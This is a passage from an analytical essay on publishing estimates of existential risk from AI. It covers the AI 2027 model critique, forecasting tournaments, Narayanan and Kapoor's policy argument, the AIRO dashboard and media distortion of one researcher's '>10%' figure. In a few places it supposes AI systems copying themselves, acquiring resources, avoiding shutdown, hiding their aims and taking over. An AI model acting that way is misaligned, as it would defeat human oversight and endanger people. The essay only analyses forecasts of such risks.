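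| The accelerating curve had too much weight | A disputed judgement | Disagreed, and later wanted to give it more |

The bug shows why running a model backwards is useful. titotal found that the formula made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the model's authors had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3% to 30%. The authors had set the current speed at about 1.1 times normal to match that estimate, but they hadn't noticed that the same formula made earlier progress slower than normal.

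On the day the critique appeared, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it would not significantly change their overall median, though Lifland later added a note saying that it might. A fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, reports that fixing the bug would have moved the model's median back by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the authors' own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's inputs and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

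The authors still rejected the claim that the model was bad, and described corrections of this size as normal in a young field. For instance, correcting some key inputs in an earlier model by Tom Davidson moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. They may be right that such errors are common, but that is a reason for readers to give any such model little weight until someone outside the team has checked it.

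They also gave two reasons for keeping the accelerating curve. First, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Second, they argued that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters these should improve quickly across all of them. titotal doubted that long tasks were easier in this way for AI systems, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from, and correcting the code could not resolve that disagreement.

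The team still disagreed about some of the model's inputs. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set the bar at six weeks. If METR's long-run trend continues, AI reaches the lower bar in 2031 and the higher one in 2035, so this disagreement shifts the forecast by four years.

Changing the inputs would not have exposed the faults in the model's structure. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader describes opening the code before the critique appeared and setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. The reader still missed how strange the curve was, along with several of the other problems. titotal found them by writing out the equations, plotting the results and comparing the code with the text. titotal also wrongly claimed that the write-up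 omitted a parameter, then found it in a table and apologised.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* treats the exchange as a model of how to get useful criticism by publishing a wrong answer at length, listening to the replies and making the next version less wrong. titotal was willing to spend a great deal of spare time on the critique, which helped, and many authors won't find such a critic. titotal had meant to ignore the forecast, but took it up partly because the story was famous and the forecast kept spreading.

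The group's online model of December 2025 uses a somewhat different milestone, so its dates don't continue the earlier series. The milestone is an "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

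One reason for those moves was a new version of METR's measurements. New evidence made the new model's dates earlier, after corrections had made the old model's dates later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again, and somewhat more confidence because the modelling and evidence had improved.

### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute tried bringing people with different views together, whereas Titotal and Aschenbrenner wrote their criticisms at a distance. In the summer of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated a long list of risks, discussed them in four stages and revised their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for well-argued written explanations. Because the long-range forecasts could not be checked until 2100, the institute used "reciprocal scoring",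 which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

The two groups ended the tournament with very different estimates of the risk from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Few people had changed their minds substantially.

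The gap between the experts and the superforecasters shrinks as the deadline gets later. The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. Superforecasters who expected similar dangers but slower progress would produce much the same pattern, but so would superforecasters who found very small numbers easier to give for near dates. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence about the cause.

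The tournament is weaker evidence about how well arguments persuade people than its name suggests. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that most superforecasters there had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. Another complained of careless answers. A third suspected that people had anchored on Ord's estimate of 10% and Carlsmith's similar one, which were both in the background material. Forecasters may have been reluctant to go above the highest estimate that seemed respectable.

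Forecasting also closed at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. One of the shorter-range questions was about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI appears to have spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. This suggests that the experts had judged AI progress better, but it is only one question, and when a cost is growing, a forecast that is too low will always be proved wrong sooner than one that is too high.

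The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023 in a smaller study, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps. The concerned camp were all specialists, and their median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptical camp's median was 0.12%. One sceptic wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that nine of the camp's eleven members were superforecasters and the other two, including the commenter, were specialists.

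After weeks of reading, discussion and joint work on forecasting questions, neither camp had moved substantially towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews, as a summary of his article quotes him, concluded that if missing information or a lack of contact with opposing views had caused the disagreement, so much exposure to both would have changed people's beliefs more. But the institute had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, and at least one sceptic had written publicly in defence of slow progress. People in the middle, who have less invested in an answer, might respond differently to the same arguments. The later journal version is titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025).

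The two camps' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned camp. The main lesson of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. This smaller gap suggests that much of the dispute is about how quickly AI will become dangerous and how well people will adapt in the meantime.

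But the longer-term question also used a broader definition, which counted large falls in population and very low reported well-being as well as extinction. The rise in the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 30% therefore reflects both the later deadline and the broader definition, and their answers don't show how much comes from each. A question about existential catastrophe within a thousand years, using the original definition, would have separated the two.

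Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. The two camps often differed on which questions mattered most. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap between the camps by an average of about one percentage point out of twenty, taken over the possible answers.

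That is a small change for so much work, although the average may hide a larger one if the answer surprises one side. It is also consistent with the camps' similar forecasts over a thousand years. If they disagree mainly about the middle and later decades of this century, events before 2030 can resolve only a little of that disagreement, even with well-chosen questions.

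## Should numbers that rest on judgement be published at all?

If weeks of organised argument barely moved anyone, perhaps nobody had evidence strong enough to do so. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the situation with existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on the estimates. They republished the essay in October 2026, when such figures were getting more attention than ever. Their argument runs as follows:

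1. Nobody has comparable past events from which to calculate the risk, or a tested theory from which to derive it, so every estimate is a guess.
2. Nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at guessing the probability of events this rare.
3. The people who make the guesses probably lean towards high figures.
4. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons it can defend in public, and a guess is not such a reason.

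The conclusion applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasts of existential risk, and think companies may find them useful. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, as long as readers can see the process and the evidence. In the new introduction, they add that they aren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities, and don't accuse anyone of meaning to mislead. They think forecasting is valuable in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the persuasion tournament.

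### No comparable cases and no tested theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI risk, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

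A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact must be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no similar theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not settle whether people could control that AI.

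They also doubt that allowing for model error helps. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were, so a forecaster who uses the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg still has to guess both.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that many of the gravest risks have no clear reference class, but people still have to make decisions about them. She cites James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting an American presidential election from only those held before 1804. Acton still thinks such forecasts are worth attempting, partly because they make people ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

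Hickman's best example is a question that Metaculus opened on 11 December 2021, asking whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% four days later, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the meantime, *Foreign Policy* had published an article saying an attack was unlikely, and Al Jazeera had published one saying it wouldn't happen.

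This is a good reason to use probabilities for unusual events, though it is only one question. It gives less support to estimates of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts about geopolitics, where forecasters can study earlier wars and watch troops gather at a border. Nobody knows which early signs, if any, would similarly help forecasters predict an AI catastrophe.

Hickman and her opponents also disagree about how to interpret unstable numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the tournament's results partly because repeating it might produce different ones. Hickman thinks tracking such changes is one of the main purposes of forecasting. She is right about changes caused by new evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor also meant changes caused by rewording the question, and readers would learn nothing about the risk from those.

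### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's earlier successes aren't enough reason to trust an estimate the forecaster can't explain. For example, someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections would not convince them that aliens were about to land. They also use a thought experiment to argue that an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

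Two forecasters, F and G, each assess a large number of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for F's score to be 95% likely to beat G's?

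The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If ε is G's lowest forecast, here 0.01, then F's average advantage over all events is roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. Detecting an average advantage of size d takes a number of forecasts that grows in proportion to 1/d², which gives:

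- logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴, or about a hundred million forecasts
- Brier score: 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion forecasts

These are rough orders of magnitude, but they are still useful. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Even if the first has a better overall record on everyday questions, that record is almost no reason to prefer the 1% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and call this kind of exaggeration empirically undetectable, but that conclusion depends on their assumptions. In their setup, F and G assess different events, so one may get an easier set. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1% of events where their forecasts differ, and most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability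 below 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

A simpler test is to check how often events given a low probability happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and 1% is right each time, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5%. Researchers could therefore use about 300 questions to detect overestimation by a forecaster who never goes below 1%, but they would need about 30,000 for one who never goes below 1 in 10,000. Even a forecaster who passed might be bad at estimating the risk from AI, because the rare events in the test would be so different, so the argument depends on its first premise more than the large numbers suggest.

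Hickman would make more use of the forecasting questions that do get answered. She thinks people should put less trust in someone's views on where AI is heading if that person has repeatedly been surprised by the pace of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters can build a meaningful record on AI milestones, but they treat that record as evidence only of how well those forecasters will predict further milestones.

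The first of their two arguments that estimates lean high is about who makes the estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and within the safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Aird and Carlsmith made similar admissions about people who estimate existential risk, so both sides agree on this point.

The second part concerns incentives. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But they explain in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean, which is the right figure for a bet or a budget and not an exaggeration.

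### What a government can defend in public

The fourth premise, from political philosophy, is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Some people and companies would lose a lot from such a ban, and officials would have to explain why a speculative risk justified those losses.

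Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a researcher on AI risk, asked in a comment how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. He agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to do good if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. They give this as their reason for examining why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. The principle is defensible, and someone could hold it whatever they thought of the danger. But it does not support the claim that restrictions would make things worse, which needs separate evidence.

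Their rule for choosing policies also relies on an unstated probability. Suppose an emergency plan costs $1 billion and its only benefit would be to halve the chance of an AI catastrophe. The rule excludes the plan because it would be worthless if the risk were negligible. A government certain that the risk was zero would make the same choice. The rule allows better computer security, which is useful anyway. Following the rule does little harm if enough good measures have such side benefits, but a lot if the most important ones don't.

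In their new introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers that these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method. Neither does Hellman's estimate of nuclear war, since two of its four inputs are opinions, yet governments still have to make decisions about nuclear war. They usually defend those decisions with reasons and seldom with a percentage. An author who publishes the steps behind an estimate supplies such reasons. A minister could tell voters that companies may be tempted to release systems they can't control, without mentioning Carlsmith's 65%, and voters would know the argument even if they rejected it.

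Another comment on the essay raises a problem with using a total in policy. A government needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a total doesn't show. If people were sure they could deflect any asteroid, the risk of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. An author can help by estimating the risk with and without a particular measure. This is easier for a specific law than for "no precautions at all", which Christiano doubted was a coherent possibility for AI.

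### Words instead of numbers

The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more hostile to these forecasts, and told The Irish Times in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that they do more harm than good. She regards predictions as guesses influenced by what people want, and has written that estimates of AI risk vary so much because "we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably nearer the truth than higher ones. She would have no grounds for that view if she had no idea at all, so she must have some reasons for it, which other people could examine.

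Narayanan and Kapoor make similar judgements when they call a risk negligible or a result likely. Hickman asks how much they think restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates they want policies to cover. She argues that people who avoid numbers still make claims about probability, but in words that others interpret differently.

There is good evidence that people interpret the same expression of probability differently. In one experiment, 23 NATO officers assigned a probability to each of a list of common phrases. Their answers for the same phrase varied widely, and some fell outside the ranges that the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent had proposed in 1964.

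The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from one of these reports and say what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers differed from the official definitions even when the volunteers could consult them, and varied with the volunteers' own opinions about climate change. In a larger study of 24 countries, published in 2014, Budescu's team found that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought people's interpretations closer to the definitions.

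Words are even less suited to existential risk, where the disagreements are mostly about small probabilities. A 9% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance are both "very unlikely" by the panel's definitions, though the first is 90,000 times as large.

But readers can misjudge numbers too. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone with a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a plain statement of concern without a probability, like the one the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, although they strongly disagree with what it said.

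That complaint is strongest against a number on its own. Carlsmith uses numbers to make disagreement more productive, and an example of Hickman's shows how they can, partly by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand and the worried person only to 10.2%. She says this is because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%.

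The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of later estimating the risk at one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's estimate, ten times the figure the sceptic gave. Either the starting figure is too low or the reaction to the attack is too strong. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake.

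### Structure without a total

An author who distrusts a final figure can publish the steps, scenarios and reasons without the probabilities. The project that turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model began this way, with a 147-page report that mapped the arguments about AI risk without estimating the result. One of the project's researchers described the map as very complicated and still incomplete when they published it.

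Harford uses a business example to show why structure can matter more than a total. The planner Kees van der Heijden once met strategists from a large mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have known that customers would want laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 5% would still need to know whether to prepare for a reckless company, a war or a slow loss of control.

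Leaving out only the total achieves little, because readers of the pandemic estimate can multiply 20% by 6% themselves. If the author also leaves out the inputs, readers can't see which steps the author considers doubtful or run a sensitivity test. Leaving out the numbers therefore suits only an author who has no best guess.

### Thresholds for action

The same researcher from the modelling project proposed starting from the decision, by working out at what level of risk the choice would change. Analysts would then collect estimates, models and expert opinions to get a rough range. If the decision would be the same at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, more analysis is unnecessary. If the range crosses a threshold, analysts would split the problem into parts and study those that could settle which side of the threshold the risk is on.

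*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on only one such threshold. It argues that AI risk deserves urgent investigation and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that they can't be confident humanity would survive. This condition is much weaker than a 1% chance of extinction, so people with very different estimates of the chance of extinction could accept it.

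A threshold settles an argument only when the competing estimates fall on the same side of it. Both camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had medians above 0.1%, and one sceptic said the sceptical camp broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high. But a threshold of 1% falls between the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the concerned camp's 20%. The appropriate threshold also depends on the action being considered. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 1% chance of billions of deaths, taken at face value in a cost-benefit calculation, could justify stopping AI development. A funder deciding whether to pay for more research could reasonably act on a much lower probability.

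A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland shows how a threshold can hide what people are estimating. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Many risk management systems treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts still put five of the 24 risks above 10% when they assumed cost-effective precautions.

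The survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and comparable harm to democracy or privacy. A single AI accident that cost less than Hurricane Katrina could qualify. "Above the tolerable level" summarises the answers fairly, but it could badly mislead a reader who assumed it referred to human extinction.

### Forecasting smaller harms

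Another approach is to forecast serious events that happen often enough for the forecasts to be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, does this with people and AI systems. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 by the panel that Narayanan advises. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%.

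The experts also thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Together with the 62%, this implies a chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If 2035 passes without one, and nothing else changes, the 62% should fall to about 45%. Readers can hold forecasters accountable for figures like these within the forecasters' careers.

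The same survey tied its estimates of the larger danger, a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, to the observable pace of AI progress. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which figure applies, although neither will have been tested.

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI systems make the forecasts. The project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), explains that each system searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, and that the process runs every week. The headline figure is the median of four leading models. It covers a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. These were the results on 10 September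 2026, with the human experts' answers to similar questions, from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute's launch post:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI: AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI: human experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
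| Catastrophe from any cause: human experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' figures for AI ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The launch post gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as 6%, while Harford gave it as less than 5%. A weekly update may explain the difference, and anyone who quotes such a dashboard should include the date they accessed it.

AIRO also forecasts much smaller disasters, including epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their users' wishes. Events can reach a given level of harm through deaths, illness or economic loss, and one level is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. These forecasts are the most likely to show whether the models that produce them can be trusted. The models can also answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, so researchers could collect the large sets of rare events needed to test whether the models exaggerate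 risks.

AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 one of them equalled superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. A system from the start-up Mantic then beat every human in the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). The questions included who would win Colombia's presidential election and how a Shakira song would do in the charts. But how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question is unsettled, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. When the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor object to trusting an election forecaster about aliens, and their objection applies equally to AI forecasters.

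Forecasters who need checkable questions are also tempted to ask about whatever is easiest to check. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate examinations. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it had almost no bearing on policy. Deaths and financial losses are better measures because they matter in themselves.

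It is harder to say what small disasters can reveal about large ones. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs both, but a power cut caused by faulty software may have little in common with a takeover by power-seeking AI systems. If small accidents proved much more frequent than forecasters expected, that would be a reason to doubt the forecasters' confidence in existing safeguards. A decade with few accidents would be weaker evidence of safety, since a system hiding its aims, as Carlsmith imagined, would have good reason to avoid causing them.

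## What happens when the number circulates without its model?

AIRO publishes its forecasts with definitions, explanations and a weekly record. A far more famous estimate from the same month was a single sentence in a social media post. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

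Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts. After writing that AI might wipe out humanity, Hubinger gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

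The two men made different claims, though both mentioned a decade:

| | Coxon's post | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI "could kill us all" | AI kills all humans |
| Probability | None | More than 10% |
| Deadline | The end of the decade | Within the next decade |
| Whose belief | "The people building AI" | His own |

Some writers mixed up the claims, but many reporters kept them apart. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes both men at length, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

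### The deadline and the author

The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and deadline, although the key points below it credit the figure to Hubinger. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger exactly, but a few paragraphs later refers to a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us by 2030. According to the Irish Times, a "whistleblower" at Anthropic gave a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup, which is also in 2030.

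Changing the deadline changes the claim a lot. Hubinger's decade presumably runs to September 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, just over four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036 if it continued at the same yearly rate. Hubinger may well think the risk is uneven, but he didn't say how, so nobody can work out a figure for 2030 from his post.

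Crediting Coxon with the 10% was at first a mistake, because neither his resignation post nor the interview he gave the next day for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contained a percentage. Two days after the interview, TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reported that he put the chance at 10% within ten years if nobody reined in the companies. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, may have described his view correctly when it later credited him with 10% within ten years, but it left out the condition. Someone who expects governments to rein in the companies could accept Coxon's 10% and still put the overall risk much lower.

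The 2030 date is also Coxon's. According to i24NEWS, he repeated on CNN that AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. But "could" doesn't specify a probability, and someone who thought the chance was 1% might use the same word.

### The number and the outcome

*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omits the "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, and its summary adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance". Hubinger's claim implies this, but so would an estimate of one in a billion.

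In a television interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying that "we think" the chance is more than 10%. Hubinger wrote "we" only about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and used "I personally" for the number. It isn't clear how many of his colleagues would give a similar figure. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views but is not sure it is a majority.

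The outcome was repeated most accurately, since nearly every version kept the death of all humans. Lambert, who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, still credits Hubinger with being clear about it. But the original wording is slightly ambiguous. Several reports described a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to do it, and Hubinger's own "it" refers back to a sentence about what AI could do. Since he gave a deadline, the natural reading is that he meant the chance that AI kills all humans, but "will" would have removed the doubt.

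Different outcomes are more easily confused when writers list several people's figures together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of extinction and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10% to 25%. Things could go really badly without human extinction, so her table may attribute to him a prediction he never made.

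Caveats are also easy to lose. According to Zeteo, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Harford quotes what appears to be the same interview, in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

These changes are easy to find, but they may not have misled most people who heard about the estimate. By the time Zeteo copied Hubinger's post, it had about 40 million views on X, and anyone who read it there saw his exact words. The episode is better evidence of which parts of a statement get changed when others repeat it than of how many people were misled.

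### What people objected to

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects even to the accurate version. He argues that when the head of a safety team gives a percentage, most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he sees no past cases or tested methods behind such a figure, whereas epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to draw on. He accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare beliefs, and that technical people should warn the public about serious dangers, but he wants them to do so without made-up numbers.

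Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college only in 2019 and that Coxon had worked in the field for three years. This is a weaker objection, because by Gold's own account a researcher with forty years' experience would have no extinctions to learn from either. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) makes the more useful point that Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believe but less well placed to judge whether AI could kill everyone, which depends on subjects such as how wars work. A reader can therefore treat the posts as good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but as much weaker evidence about the size of the danger.

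Hubinger gave readers little help with the second question. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI might wipe people out. Critics could dispute any of the six premises behind Carlsmith's estimate, but Hubinger's post left them only the total or Hubinger himself to dispute, and several criticized him personally. Marcus disagrees with Coxon but complained that people were spreading false claims about him, including one about how long he had worked at Anthropic.

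Harford asks what such forecasts are for. People also make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. One of his examples, taken from Véliz's book, is the astrologer of King Louis XI of France. The astrologer had correctly predicted a death at court, and the king planned to have him killed. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to spare him whether or not the prediction was true.

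Some people suspected a similar motive in September. The computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Hubinger remained at the company, but admitting that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence would be an odd way to promote it. An author's motive matters most when the number comes without reasons that readers can check.

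For Véliz, the answer depends on who is estimating. The Irish Times illustrates this with nine expert forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200, and a larger group, which it describes as 89 superforecasters and other experts, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The comparison exaggerates her point, because the first group estimated a less extreme outcome over an extra century. The 0.38% was also the median for the superforecasters alone in the persuasion tournament. The eightfold gap between them and the tournament's AI experts supports Véliz better, because both groups answered the same question with the same deadline.

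She also told the newspaper that fear can paralyse people or make them hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. That is a reason to be careful with frightening numbers, even well-supported ones.

According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If Hubinger meant his figure as a credence, the outsiders understood him correctly, because a credence of 10% means one chance in ten, however uncertain the grounds. An author who is worried but has no idea how likely catastrophe is should say so instead of giving a number.

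### Why silence can mislead too

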